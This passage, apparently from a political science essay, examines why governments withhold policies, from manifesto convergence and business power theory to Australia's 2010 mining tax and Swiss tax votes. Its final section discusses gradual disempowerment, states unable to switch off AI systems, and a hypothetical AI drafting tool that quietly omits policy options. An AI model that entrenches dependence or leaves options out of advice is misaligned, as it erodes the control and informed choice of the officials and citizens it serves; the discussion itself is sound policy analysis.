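Where voters were furthest to the left, with an average of 4.31, moving from the least to the most globalized economy in the data shifted a party about 14.6 points to the right on the 200-point manifesto scale, a large shift of about two-thirds of the standard deviation of party scores. When Ward and colleagues left voters out of the calculation, they found a shift of only 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance. A study that averages over all countries can therefore miss a constraint that strongly affects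 some of them.

The model predicts little pressure on social democrats in Sweden and Denmark, because voters there were near the middle of the scale. It predicts more in Spain and Italy, which had left-leaning voters and fairly open economies. This is surprising because scholars have often asked whether globalization threatens the left in Scandinavia.

The model predicts no effect where the average voter was to the right of about 5.7, but parties there moved significantly to the left as economies opened. Ward and colleagues did not test whether voters reject left-wing programmes because they expect investors to defeat them. Left parties might instead have moved to the right because their leaders came to believe that markets work better, and their manifestos would look the same.

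Ezrow and Hellwig (2014), in *Responding to Voters or Responding to Markets*, asked whether parties still follow public opinion in an open economy. They compared changes in parties' positions between elections with changes in the average voter's position, using manifestos from 18 countries between 1977 and 2009. Across all parties they found no reliable relationship. Among parties that had led a government at some point, they estimated that

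movement per point of voter movement = 3.65 − 4.55 × openness

where openness runs from 0 to 1. France scored 0.57 in 1988, which gives 1.06, so its governing parties would have moved about as far as voters did. By 2007 France scored 0.75, which gives 0.24. The average in the data was 0.79, which gives almost nothing, and the estimated effect of voters was statistically reliable only below 0.70.

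Ezrow and Hellwig found much the same with different data, based on where voters placed the parties. But when they also counted parties that had only been junior coalition partners as governing parties, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps parties learn to worry about markets only by leading a government, or perhaps the finding is less robust than it looks.

A party that stops following voters also need not become more like its rivals. Two parties could stay at 3 and 7 on a left-right scale for thirty years while public opinion shifted around them. Ezrow and Hellwig's finding suggests that something other than voters influences governing parties in open economies. They argue that market actors do, and cite surveys in which managers of leading firms placed themselves to the right of the average voter in all ten countries compared, though the difference in Italy was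 too small to be reliable.

### Manifestos that moved left

Other studies of manifestos find movement in the opposite direction.

| Study | Data | Left parties as economies open | Right parties as economies open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | 15 countries, 1973–2002 | Move right where voters lean left | No reliable change |
| Adam and Ftergioti | 18 countries, 1970–2015 | No change | Move left |
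| *Economic globalization and the economic policy positions of parties* | 51 countries, 1970–2014 | Move left | Move left |

Adam and Ftergioti (2019) find that parties in Western Europe converged because the right moved towards the left. *Economic globalization and the economic policy positions of parties* reports a general leftward shift, with large differences between countries. One explanation is that people who lose from foreign competition demand protection and welfare, and parties of every kind want their votes. A conservative party that promises better unemployment benefits may therefore be anticipating a reaction from voters rather than investors. Convergence alone does not show whose reaction parties fear, but its direction in these two studies is hard to reconcile with a fear of investors.

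The history of social democratic parties is similarly mixed. *More Left or Left No More* (2022) covers 369 elections in 20 Western European countries between 1944 and 2021. Over that period, the main social democratic parties increased their emphasis on traditional left-wing economic goals, almost entirely because of manifestos published after 2010. The increase was largest for welfare, education and equality, while the parties gave less space to economic planning, nationalisation, and a category that combines price controls with minimum wages.

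Nationalisation and planning reduce investors' control over production, while spending on schools mostly does not. A party that feared investors might well drop nationalisation and planning from its manifesto and promise more school spending instead. But planning had also lost much of its intellectual support by the 1990s, so the same pattern could reflect a change of mind.

### Bold words, similar governments

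Party manifestos can diverge even when governments adopt similar policies. The French Socialists won power in 1981 on a programme of nationalisation and redistribution, but President François Mitterrand turned to austerity less than two years later. Spain's Socialist government cut public sector pay by 5 per cent in 2010. A researcher who read only manifestos would miss such retreats.

*More Left or Left No More* offers some evidence that being in government makes parties more careful before the vote as well. Social democrats who wrote their manifesto while in government tended to give left-wing economic goals less space than those in opposition. A party in opposition can also make a bold promise at little risk if it doubts it will win, or if it expects to blame a coalition partner for dropping it.

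Manifestos can also change without a matching change in policy. The political scientist Brian Burgoon notes that many scholars expect open economies to make parties demand more welfare but to have little effect on policy, partly because globalization can make welfare harder to supply. Ward and colleagues checked whether the pressure they found in manifestos also appeared in tax rates between 1995 and 2007. They found it in taxes on labour and consumption, but found no reliable relationship for corporate tax or the top rate of income tax, which investors and the rich presumably mind most.

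Ezrow and Hellwig cite research by Elin Naurin showing that governing parties mostly keep their campaign promises, which suggests that manifestos are a reasonable guide to what parties will do. But parties that drop every risky promise before the campaign will also keep most of the promises they make, so a high rate of kept promises can occur even when policy is severely constrained.

### Emphasis, error and silence

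The Manifesto Project measures how much space a party gives a subject, and the left–right score calculated from this is used as a measure of the party's position. The score can therefore change when the position does not. If the party whose manifesto has 300 left-wing quasi-sentences, 100 right-wing ones and 600 others keeps every word and adds 1,000 quasi-sentences on culture and the environment, which do not count towards the score, its left-wing and right-wing percentages halve and its score moves from −20 to −10. A conservative rival at +20 that did the same would move to +10. On the 0 to 10 scale, the parties would go from 4 and 6 to 4.5 and 5.5, and Dalton's index would fall from 2 to 1, although neither party had changed any economic policy.

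Party manifestos may have converged. *How economic integration affects party issue emphases*, which covers 49 countries between 1961 and 2010, finds that parties in more integrated economies converge in their economic positions and talk more about non-economic issues. It argues that parties that can no longer differ credibly on the economy look for other issues to compete on. Some of the apparent convergence could come from parties writing less about the economy. The political scientist Peter Mair similarly expected parties to eventually leave out issues that the EU decides. Dropping an issue and agreeing about it both narrow voters' choice, but a score based on percentages of manifesto text does not distinguish between them.

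Parties also rarely write that they oppose better schools or hospitals. *More Left or Left No More* gives the example of a party that promises to improve the quality of welfare by reducing the state's role in it. The Manifesto Project's categories do not distinguish this well from a promise to expand the welfare state. The equality category covers both a fairer distribution of income and an end to racial or sexual discrimination, so a party can look more left-wing on the economy by writing more about discrimination.

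Coders make mistakes as well. Usually one person codes a whole manifesto, and some pairs of categories, such as equality and welfare, are easy to confuse. Ezrow and Hellwig repeated their analysis using only the changes in position that were larger than the estimated error, which left 156 of 252. More than a third of the changes in their main analysis might therefore have been noise, but their result held for the remaining 156.

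Better coding would not show why a party omits a policy. A party that has dropped nationalisation because it fears investors and a party that has lost interest in it both score zero in that category. Manifestos may also converge because voters' preferences have converged, even if no party fears investors. Parties also tend not to state unpopular positions, so a manifesto may omit a policy that the party intends to carry out.

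### Language models as coders

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to estimate parties' positions from manifestos. This avoids some of these problems because a researcher can ask a model for a party's position instead of counting sentences. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) averaged several models' estimates of party positions on six issues. The averages correlated highly with country specialists' ratings, and the method costs hundreds of dollars, compared with millions for hand-coding. Coalition agreements have no expert ratings, but the models' estimates for them matched what theory would predict from the coalition members' positions more often than hand-coded estimates did.

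British manifestos have become a standard test for systems that score political text. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) uses 18,263 sentences from the three main parties' manifestos between 1987 and 2010, each coded by four to six political scientists. Scores from JEV, one of the systems it tests, correlated at 0.97 with the positions the experts assigned on the economy and at 0.92 on social policy. The published figures for the older model GPT-4o were slightly higher.

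Even correlations this high don't show that a model gets the distance between parties right, which a study of convergence needs. A model that placed every party halfway between its true position and the centre would put parties at 4 and 6 when experts put them at 3 and 7. Its correlation with the experts would be perfect, but Dalton's index would be half what it should be. A high correlation is also fairly easy to achieve when Labour's manifesto is nearly always to the left of the Conservatives'. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (2023) provides a stricter check by comparing manifestos from the same party in different years, and the best models matched the experts there too.

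*How Green Is Your Manifesto* (2026) used three models to score 41 manifestos from the 2024 European elections on environment and climate policy, and compared the scores for 25 of the parties with specialists' ratings in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. The models put the parties in much the same order as the experts did. The spread of the models' scores was almost identical to that of the experts' ratings on one scale and 15 per cent wider on the other. The models also rated parties greener, by 0.74 points on one scale and 0.83 on the other. The paper suggests that experts take a party's record in government into account, while the models score only its promises.

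An error that shifts every party equally does not affect the distance between them, so this bias matters little for measuring convergence. If the paper's explanation is right, the gap between the two ratings might be useful as a rough measure of how far a party's actions fall short of its words. But experts may also be reacting to a party's reputation, which can outlast a change in its policies.

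The models' estimates may also reflect political commentary in their training data. That data probably includes a great deal about Tony Blair's Labour Party, and a model might place the party's 1997 manifesto near the centre because commentators did. Its estimate would then not be independent evidence that Labour had moved. Removing names and dates from the text would help, although a model could still identify the party from its slogans.

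## Telling fear of a reaction from agreement with the policy

Suppose the finance ministers of three countries have each left a tax on company profits out of the budget. The first wants the tax but keeps quiet out of *fear* that large employers will leave. The second is in *agreement* with the employers that taxing profits is a poor way to raise money, and would think so even if no employer could leave. The third also sincerely dislikes the tax, but her party campaigned for it thirty years ago, gave up after several employers moved abroad, and has since taught its younger members that serious parties do not propose such things. This is *adaptation*, in which long constraint has changed what people want.

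The three budgets look the same, just as different causes produced identical records in the model of ten reforms. Only the frightened minister is holding back a proposal, because her colleagues in the other two countries would not introduce the levy even if the threat vanished tomorrow. Adaptation differs from agreement in its history. If employers had never been able to leave, the party that adapted would probably still want the levy.

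Voters can also adapt their views. A minister who wants the levy and does not fear employers may still leave it out because voters have learned to see it as reckless.

Adaptation is close to what Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View*, called the third dimension of power. The first is winning open disputes, which Dahl studied, and the second is keeping issues off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz added. In the third, one person has power over another by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants", against that person's real interests. This can happen without anyone planning it. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the term adaptive preferences for wants that adjust to what people can get, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster denies that power can produce such preferences, but Lukes and the sociologist LaDawn Haglund disagree in *Power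 and Luck*.

### When business is merely lucky

If a minister agrees with employers, the employers get what they want without having any power over her, and Barry would call them lucky. By the same reasoning, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

The political scientist Keith Dowding calls capitalists *systematically lucky*. Governments in capitalist economies want investment and growth for their own reasons, so business often gets its way without acting. Dowding considers a group powerful, rather than only lucky, if it can respond when somebody challenges its interests.

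Dowding adds that capitalists have no need to intervene partly because politicians may be afraid they would. Proposals that politicians withhold out of that fear are cases of anticipated reaction, so a count of suppressed proposals should include them, even if Dowding treats this advantage as luck.

Lukes and Haglund object that luck explains very little. A lottery winner is lucky once, but if the same group benefits decade after decade, something must keep producing the result. They note that the Scandinavian countries are also capitalist but have distributed income and welfare differently, which they attribute to political choices. They do accept Dowding's warning against assuming that somebody must be to blame whenever a group is powerless. Hindmoor and McGeechan (2013) ask in the subtitle of *Luck, Systematic Luck and Business Power* whether business is lucky all the way down or tries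 hard to get what it wants without trying. An industry could spend ten years lobbying for the right to move money abroad and then get its way for thirty years without lobbying, and a researcher who studied only those thirty years would attribute its success to luck.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose each of the three governments proposes two of the ten reforms, and an international agreement then prevents firms from leaving. The frightened government proposes all ten the following year. The government that agrees with employers still proposes two. The adapted government also proposes two at first, but it regains interest in one more reform every three years, so it proposes six after twelve years and all ten after twenty-four.

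A researcher would need to look after both two years and twenty-four years, because she could not tell adaptation from agreement at the first date alone, or adaptation from fear at the second alone. In practice, much else would change between the two dates. For example, new ministers might come to want the reforms for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

| Evidence | Fear | Agreement | Adaptation | Explanations it fails to separate |
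|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials say in private | They want the policy but expect a reaction | They think the policy is bad | They think the policy is bad, or have never considered it | Agreement and adaptation |
| What a party proposes with no hope of office | It proposes the policy, then drops it when it might win | It never proposes the policy | It no longer proposes the policy | Agreement and adaptation |
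| Proposals soon after the threat ends | They appear | They do not appear | They do not appear | Agreement and adaptation |
| Proposals twenty years after the threat ends | They have been appearing for years | They do not appear | They have gradually returned | Fear and adaptation, if nobody looked earlier |
| Proposals after officials learn that the threat is weak | They appear, unless officials also fear voters | They do not appear | They do not appear at first | Agreement and adaptation, and agreement and fear of voters |

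Private statements are better evidence of whether someone agrees with a policy than public ones. The Czech writer Václav Havel described a greengrocer under communism who displays a sign reading "Workers of the World, Unite!" because everybody does and he wants to be left alone. Someone counting such signs would take him for a supporter of the regime.

But researchers also need to weigh private statements, along the lines Fairfield and Charman propose, by how likely each would be under the other explanations. Bell and Hindmoor (2024), in *Business politics is usually about attempts to exert influence rather than power*, interviewed 25 people who handle government relations for large Australian companies. The interviewees described their work as building trust and arguing from the public interest, and one compared taking a dispute public to "hitting the nuclear button". Another said that if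 business had power over government, it probably wouldn't need to lobby.

That last remark fits anticipated reactions well, since companies don't need to lobby against proposals that ministers are afraid to make. The lobbyists could truthfully say they had threatened nobody, but they could not know what ministers feared. Bell and Hindmoor accept that a minister may imagine an attack that nobody has threatened, and that such perceptions matter whether or not they are well founded. They still think most lobbying is persuasion, which would make agreement a common reason for ministers not to propose a policy.

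Parties with no hope of office help distinguish fear from agreement only if the researcher follows one party over time. A small socialist party that proposes the levy shows what socialists want, not what the finance minister privately wants. If the minister's own party proposed the levy while far behind in the polls and dropped it as the gap closed, fear is a more plausible explanation than agreement. It could be fear of voters, though, and a party that expects to lose may also promise things it would never want to carry out.

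### Australia's mining tax of 2010

In May 2010 the Australian Labor government under Kevin Rudd announced a Resource Super Profits Tax, which would take 40 per cent of mining profits above a normal return, starting in 2012. Mining companies said the tax would drive investment away.

The tax was meant to avoid this. Suppose a mine costs 100 to open and its owners could earn 6 per cent elsewhere, so they need 106 back. If it brings in 130, a 40 per cent tax on the extra 24 takes 9.6 and leaves them 120.4, so the mine is still worth opening. A mine that brings in exactly 106 pays nothing. The Australia Institute (2019), a think tank, made the same argument in a submission to the Treasury and added that companies could not move the tax base offshore. It also warned that in practice governments deal with particular companies, which have their own views on bluffing.

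The threat may have been real. A company with money for only one mine might prefer a foreign one that left it with 125 after tax, although another company could then open the Australian one. A company could also reasonably doubt that later governments would honor the promise to refund part of the losses on failed mines.

Bell and Hindmoor (2014) write in *The Structural Power of Business and the Power of Ideas* that ministers did not believe the tax would endanger investment, but came to believe that the industry had persuaded many voters it would reduce investment, jobs and growth. Bell and Hindmoor think this is why the government abandoned the tax. Support for the tax fell most in the mining states of Western Australia and Queensland, and Queensland had many marginal seats.

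Rudd (2020), in *How Mitch Hooke Axed the Mining Tax and Climate Action*, puts the industry's spending on political advertising at 22.2 million Australian dollars in six weeks, with television advertisements running about 33 times a day at the peak. He blames the campaign for the defeat, so he is not a neutral source. Newspapers also seem to have helped the industry. Gilding, Merlot and colleagues, in *Media framing of the Resources Super Profits Tax*, find that news stories were heavily weighted against the tax and equated mining companies' interests with the country's.

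The government had also misjudged the smaller companies. *The power of hope* (2016) argues that ministers, on Treasury advice, assumed these companies would calculate rationally how the tax affected them. Industry leaders instead united them against the tax within days by appealing to the hope of extraordinary returns, which may lead a prospector to oppose a tax he will probably never pay.

In June 2010 Labor replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard, whose government agreed a much weaker tax with the largest companies. A later government repealed that tax in 2014. In *The real political power Down Under*, an editorial from the time of the retreat, The Independent saw no evidence for the industry's claims about investment, but noted that around half of the public had sided with the industry.

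Ministers were therefore afraid of how voters would react, not of the companies' investment decisions. They needed the votes of people who believed that their jobs depended on low mining taxes. The real effect of the tax on jobs would have mattered only if the companies had stopped investing, and the government gave way before anyone could find out whether they would. A researcher who assumed that officials will propose a policy once they know the companies' threat is weak would get this case wrong, because these ministers had thought it weak from the beginning.

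These ministers had lost in public, so they had a reason to say that their policy was harmless and that others had misled the voters. Marsh (2014), in *The Political Power of Big Business*, also disputes the analysis, arguing that Bell and Hindmoor give an incomplete account of Lindblom's theory of business power and therefore an incomplete explanation of the tax.

The episode is the kind of challenge that Dowding's test requires, and the mining companies responded effectively, so they were more than lucky in 2010. This does not show why earlier governments had left mining profits alone. Those governments may have feared the companies' reaction, or may have thought existing taxes were adequate.

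### The silence that followed

Australians were arguing in 2026 about a similar missing proposal, a 25 per cent tax on gas exports that campaigners wanted. In a radio interview published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the presenter pressed the resources minister, Madeleine King, on why she was resisting the tax. The presenter quoted Ken Henry, a former head of the Treasury whose review had led to the 2010 tax, telling the government to "just do it".

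*BHP's $25m Threat to Albo* (West, 2026) reports that Australia's Labor government considered taxing gas exporters and reducing fuel rebates for large miners, then dropped both ideas before the May budget. It quotes an unnamed insider: "We can't afford another fight with BHP." If the quotation is accurate, it is direct evidence of fear. But it comes from one anonymous source, and BHP, the country's largest mining company, was suing West's news outlet at the time.

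A column in The New Daily (2025) had offered the opposite explanation some months earlier. It called the mining and gas lobbies historically weak and attributed the government's deference to the personal preferences of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and his ministers. On this account, the industry is lucky that the government agrees with it.

Another column, in The New Daily (2026), reported that polling in Western Australia and Queensland had surprised Labor figures because taxing resource companies was popular where they had expected it to lose votes. If fear of voters had been the only obstacle, this news should have made ministers bolder. Their continued resistance is some evidence that they agreed with existing policy. But a favourable poll may not have reassured them much if they remembered that support for the 2010 tax fell once the advertisements began.

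Industry documents also leave it unclear whether officials agreed or were afraid. In a submission released under freedom of information law, the Minerals Council of Australia (2026) told the government that it would struggle with its budget deficit and growing debt unless mining investment rose significantly. An official could agree with this as an economic argument or fear it as a warning.

### Voters whose preferences have converged

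If voters in different countries have come to want the same things, their governments may propose similar policies without fearing a reaction. Fortunato, Williams and Juhl (2024), in *The Economic Roots of Cross-National Similarity in Voter Preferences*, used 179 surveys from 30 European democracies between 1976 and 2022, in which people placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). They compared every pair of countries in each year.

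Two groups of voters can have the same average position but want very different things, as when one has four voters at 5 and the other has two at 0 and two at 10. Fortunato and colleagues therefore calculated the total distance voters would have to move along the scale to make one group match the other. A smaller total means the groups are more similar. In this example, four voters would each move five places, a total of 20.

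Average self-placement in Germany and Portugal stayed close between 2004 and 2007, moving from 4.97 to 4.95 in Germany and from 5.07 to 5.16 in Portugal. But the share of people placing themselves at 4, 5 or 6 rose from 59 to 67 per cent in Germany and fell from 51 to 48 per cent in Portugal. The similarity score for the two countries dropped from 1.58 to 1.27.

Across all pairs of countries, voters became more alike over time, especially where the two economies developed a similar mix of agriculture, manufacturing and services, where the countries traded more with each other, and where both joined the European Union or the euro. The similarity score was 0.076 higher, about a third of its standard deviation, when both countries belonged to the EU and the euro. Fortunato and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time and allowed for changes common to all pairs in a given year. They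 note that interpreting these results as causal still requires assumptions, such as that voter similarity did not itself bring about the integration.

The average voter in the data moved slightly to the left, from 5.53 in 1980 to 5.34 in 2020, so this convergence does not mean that voters have come to want what investors want.

The scale also can't detect some kinds of adaptation. A woman who wanted to nationalise the banks in 1980 might have placed herself at 3. If her party has since dropped nationalisation and she has forgotten about it, she may still choose 3 because she compares herself with the people around her, even though she now wants much less. Where preferences have changed, integration may have altered people's interests or lowered their expectations. A car worker whose factory starts exporting has a good reason to favour open trade, and that reason alone doesn't make her preference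 a product of power.

### Telling people that firms may leave

Survey experiments can measure how much people's views of a tax depend on how they expect others to react. Suppose a researcher randomly divides people into groups and asks them whether they support a higher tax on profits. In a group that reads nothing beforehand, 55 per cent say yes. In another that first reads that firms may leave the country, 40 per cent say yes. The warning reduces support by 15 percentage points.

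But people in the first group will have heard such warnings for years, so their answers already include some fear. The researcher therefore tells the third group that firms could not avoid the tax by leaving, and 70 per cent say yes. The 15 points between 55 and 70 estimate how much support the expectation of departures was already suppressing. Researchers have run experiments on attitudes to company taxation in the United States and Ireland. Existing fear in the comparison group is probably a serious problem in Ireland, where the media connect the low taxes paid by multinationals with the country's growth.

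The 30 per cent in the third group who still say no may agree with business, may have adapted, or may not believe the reassurance.

A German experiment tested the threat of firms leaving by telling them how their local tax rate compared with others. Rostam-Afschar, one of the economists involved, reports that firms often misjudged how competitive their municipality was, especially on tax. Firms that received bad news were more inclined to plan a move, especially corporations and mobile firms, but most still planned to keep investing where they were. Moving from one German town to another is also much easier than leaving the country, so voters who expect a general exodus after a national tax rise are probably too pessimistic.

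Swiss voters have had several chances to tax the rich directly. In 2015 a large majority rejected a 20 per cent tax on estates above 2 million francs, with most of the revenue going to pensions. *The Politics of Inequality as Organised Spectacle* (Emmenegger and Marx 2019) asks why so many people voted against what seemed to be their own interest. It finds that business groups' arguments, repeated by allied parties and the media, strongly influenced how individuals voted. The most effective arguments created uncertainty about jobs and growth, and they were plausible because investment and employment do depend on business. Business groups were using their instrumental power, in this case campaigning, to remind voters of their structural power over the economy.

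On 30 November 2025, 78 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 per cent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs to pay for climate measures. Swissinfo's *Why calls to ‘tax the rich’ are loud, popular* (2025) describes how rich people publicly threatened to leave during the campaign. The industrialist Peter Spuhler had said in 2024 that the tax would force him to emigrate, though he later decided to stay. The government warned that Switzerland could lose up to 3.6 billion francs a year. The economist Marius Brülhart estimated that the result would be between a loss of 700 million francs and a gain of 300 million.

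In surveys, most Swiss people say they are unhappy about the growing gap between rich and poor, but many seem to have rejected the inheritance tax because they anticipated a reaction to it, as ministers do. Emmenegger, quoted by Swissinfo, adds that uncertainty favours the status quo, which in Switzerland "isn't terrible". Fear does not explain all the opposition, because the cantons guard their right to tax inheritances and the finance minister called the 2025 rate close to expropriation. Even Brülhart's estimate leaned towards a loss, so a voter who rejected the tax because it might cost the state money was not necessarily misled.

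### Whether power can produce what people want

Polsby's objection to "real interests" applies strongly to Lukes. Under Lukes's approach, a researcher could say that Swiss voters know their interests when they accept an inheritance tax and have been manipulated when they reject it. The approach is also disrespectful to voters. A woman who believes that parents should be free to leave their children whatever they have earned may vote against a tax that would benefit her without being mistaken about anything.

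Lukes and Haglund reply that ignoring the origin of people's wants is not neutral either. They cite the campaign to repeal the American estate tax, which Republicans often presented as help for small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny share of the taxed assets. A researcher who recorded farmers' support for repeal as a preference, without asking where it came from, would leave out the most interesting part of the explanation. Lukes and Haglund also say that researchers must always show that power is at work rather than assume it.

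The estate tax example suggests a limited, testable version of Lukes's claim. The belief that the tax mostly hits farms is false, so a researcher can correct it and ask the question again. If people change their answers, they themselves have rejected their earlier view. She would then need evidence that somebody with an interest in the belief had spread it, since people also make mistakes on their own. In Australia, the advertising and the fall in support provide part of that evidence. But whether the Australian tax would have reduced investment is still partly disputed, and the experiment is fair only if the information the researcher provides is fair.

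This does not work for a party that, like the fox with the grapes, has stopped wanting what it could not get. A party that gave up its levy thirty years ago may hold no false belief about what employers would have done. Lukes and Haglund concede that it is hard to know when a person's wants are her own. The best evidence would come from removing the threat and waiting, as in the fourth row of the table. If the party still does not want the levy after twenty years in which employers could not leave, there is little reason to attribute its silence to the employers' power.

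## How reliance on AI-run production could limit what governments propose

Governments anticipate that investors might sell, foreign companies might claim compensation, and voters might turn a party out. Those that hand more of their work to AI systems may also have to anticipate losing the systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, work in the economy, staff public offices and join the army. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that recruits its soldiers from the population cannot treat that population too badly. If AI systems come to do most of the work, generate most of the taxable income and run much of the police and army, governments would have less reason to serve their citizens, even if elections continue.

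Kulveit and colleagues cite the example of *rentier states*, which rely on oil or similar income instead of taxing their people. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the units of text that AI models process, applies the same reasoning to mass unemployment. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer pay taxes.

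The analogy is looser than that paper suggests. The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy. Because it had a parliament long before it had oil, it may be a better guide to how AI would affect established democracies.

Kulveit and colleagues describe governments that no longer fear how their people will react. A government that needs its people has to consider whether they will refuse to pay taxes, riot or disobey orders. Without that need, it can do more things that harm them, and it has less reason to want what helps them.

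The narrower claim examined here is that a state relying on AI-run production would stop proposing policies that might disturb that production, even though it still wanted them. In the model of ten reforms, *c* would rise for some reforms while their worth stayed the same. Either claim could be true without the other. A government that cares about its pensioners might avoid proposing a rule to protect them because the rule would interrupt the system that pays their pensions. Another might neglect its pensioners and still regulate AI companies as it liked.

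### A supplier that might withdraw

Suppose a company runs the AI system that pays a country's pensions and benefits, and ministers want to make AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. The company could end the contract. It could also stay and make the service worse, for example by raising its price or giving other customers priority when computing capacity is short. Before dropping the rule, officials would have to expect that the company would do one of these things because of the rule, and that the state would miss the service before it found another. Roughly,

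expected cost = chance of interruption × cost per week × weeks until a replacement works

Suppose an interruption would cost 40 million a week, a replacement would take 30 weeks, and the chance of withdrawal is 50 per cent. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 40 million × 30 = 600 million, so a government that values the liability rule at 500 million will not propose it.

Companies sometimes withdraw services over a law. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new act. Canada kept the act, but its government did not depend on Facebook for its operations. A company can also withdraw services because of how a state uses them rather than because of its laws. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians'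 phone calls.

This channel would leave the most evidence of the three. Officials who took the threat seriously would probably have checked the contract's notice period and estimated how long a replacement would take. The company might have written to them. But careful departments make such estimates for every important supplier, so finding one in the file would be weak evidence of why the rule disappeared. The estimate's date would be more useful, as it was for the levy that disappeared between two March drafts. It would be hard to prove that the company had deliberately worsened the service, since a late upgrade could be a punishment or an ordinary delay.

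### A system that nobody can replace in time

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. A state could be in this position with a system it owns. Suppose parliament wants an official to be able to explain every refusal of a benefit, but the system cannot produce the explanations. Enforcing the rule would mean switching the system off, which would certainly interrupt the service.

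The table assumes a cost of 40 million a week throughout, and a rule that the government values at 500 million.

| Situation | Chance of interruption | Weeks to replace | Expected cost | Does the government propose the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier may withdraw, no alternative | 50% | 30 | 600 million | No |
| Supplier may withdraw, a rival is ready | 50% | 4 | 80 million | Yes |
| Rule requires switching off, no alternative | 100% | 30 | 1,200 million | No |
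| Rule requires switching off, trained staff and a tested fallback | 100% | 4 | 160 million | Yes |

Officials in the last two rows only have to know how long their department would take to do the work another way. They don't have to work out anybody's motives. The reaction they fear would come from pensioners who had not been paid, since a breakdown is not, strictly speaking, a reaction. The mechanism resembles the one Block and Lindblom described, in which nobody has to intend the punishment.

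The number of weeks would probably grow without anyone deciding to increase it. In the first year, a department could recall the clerks it had moved to other jobs. Ten years later, those clerks would have retired, and nobody would remember the exceptions that were never written in the manual.

A researcher could trace this better through staffing records than through minutes, by checking when the department last ran the service without the AI system and whether it had ever tested doing so. The minutes might record only that the rule was undeliverable. A study using Fairfield's scheme would then class the rule as a reform that a government cannot administer, and would not count it as suppressed, even though the department could have delivered it if it had kept its clerks.

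### Options that an AI tool leaves out

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to increasingly ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the law already is. Suppose an official asks an AI tool for ways to raise 400 million a year, and none of the four costed options it gives her is a tax on the use of AI. The tool may have been told to give "realistic" options, or much of its training text may have described such a tax as a fantasy. It may also have calculated costs on the assumption that technology companies would leave the country.

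In that last case, an expected reaction removes the option even though no official expected that reaction. The official only has to believe that the list is reasonably complete. In Ontario, a minister could honestly deny that fear of arbitration had stopped any regulation, because lawyers had dealt with the matter before it reached him. But the lawyers knew, whereas here nobody in the ministry would know that an expected reaction had removed the option.

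Two recent papers suggest how this might become normal, though neither studied civil servants. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that a single AI recommendation can keep citizens' opinions close to the first answer they see, and recommends offering several. That would not help the official if all of them left out the tax. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working independently. If these teams win because they are more efficient or capable, and the values in their work differ systematically from those of people working without AI, important work could drift away from human values.

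The official could notice the gap and add the missing tax herself. She is more likely to do so if she learned her job before her office began using the tool.

The evidence could be unusually good. A ministry may keep its officials' questions and the tool's answers, and a researcher could put the same questions to the same model again, which she cannot do with a retired adviser. But suppliers withdraw old models and ministries delete logs. The logs would also show only the options the tool offered, so she would need her own list of what else it might have offered.

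### How far governments use AI to draft policy

Official evaluations mostly describe help with documents. In the last three months of 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial over the same months, and its 2025 evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

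Other British tools are used more directly in policymaking. Consult sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. In 2025 it sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and the British government reported that its results nearly matched those of officials. If the tool overlooked an objection, ministers might never see it. Parlex, announced in January 2025, helps officials anticipate reactions by searching decades of parliamentary debate for how MPs have received similar ideas. It could make officials bolder or more cautious, depending on how often they had misjudged Parliament before.

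The United States Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that generative AI uses at 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Some governments have more ambitious plans. The United Arab Emirates said in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, and ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. Neither the announcement nor the press report shows how much of a final text came from a model.

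The British evaluations measured time, satisfaction and accuracy. They did not compare the options officials offered ministers with and without the tools, a comparison that would reveal the third channel. They also tested 2024 models, which were much weaker than those officials can use now.

### What current disputes over AI policy show

Governments are already holding back on AI policy, mostly because they worry about where AI companies will invest and which country will lead in the technology, rather than because they rely on AI-run production.

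The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. A regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postpones these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into products (Raposo 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen denies that the Union was backing down. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* cites the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who thought the original date practically impossible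 to meet. If he is right, the Union would have had to postpone the duties whether or not it feared anyone's reaction.

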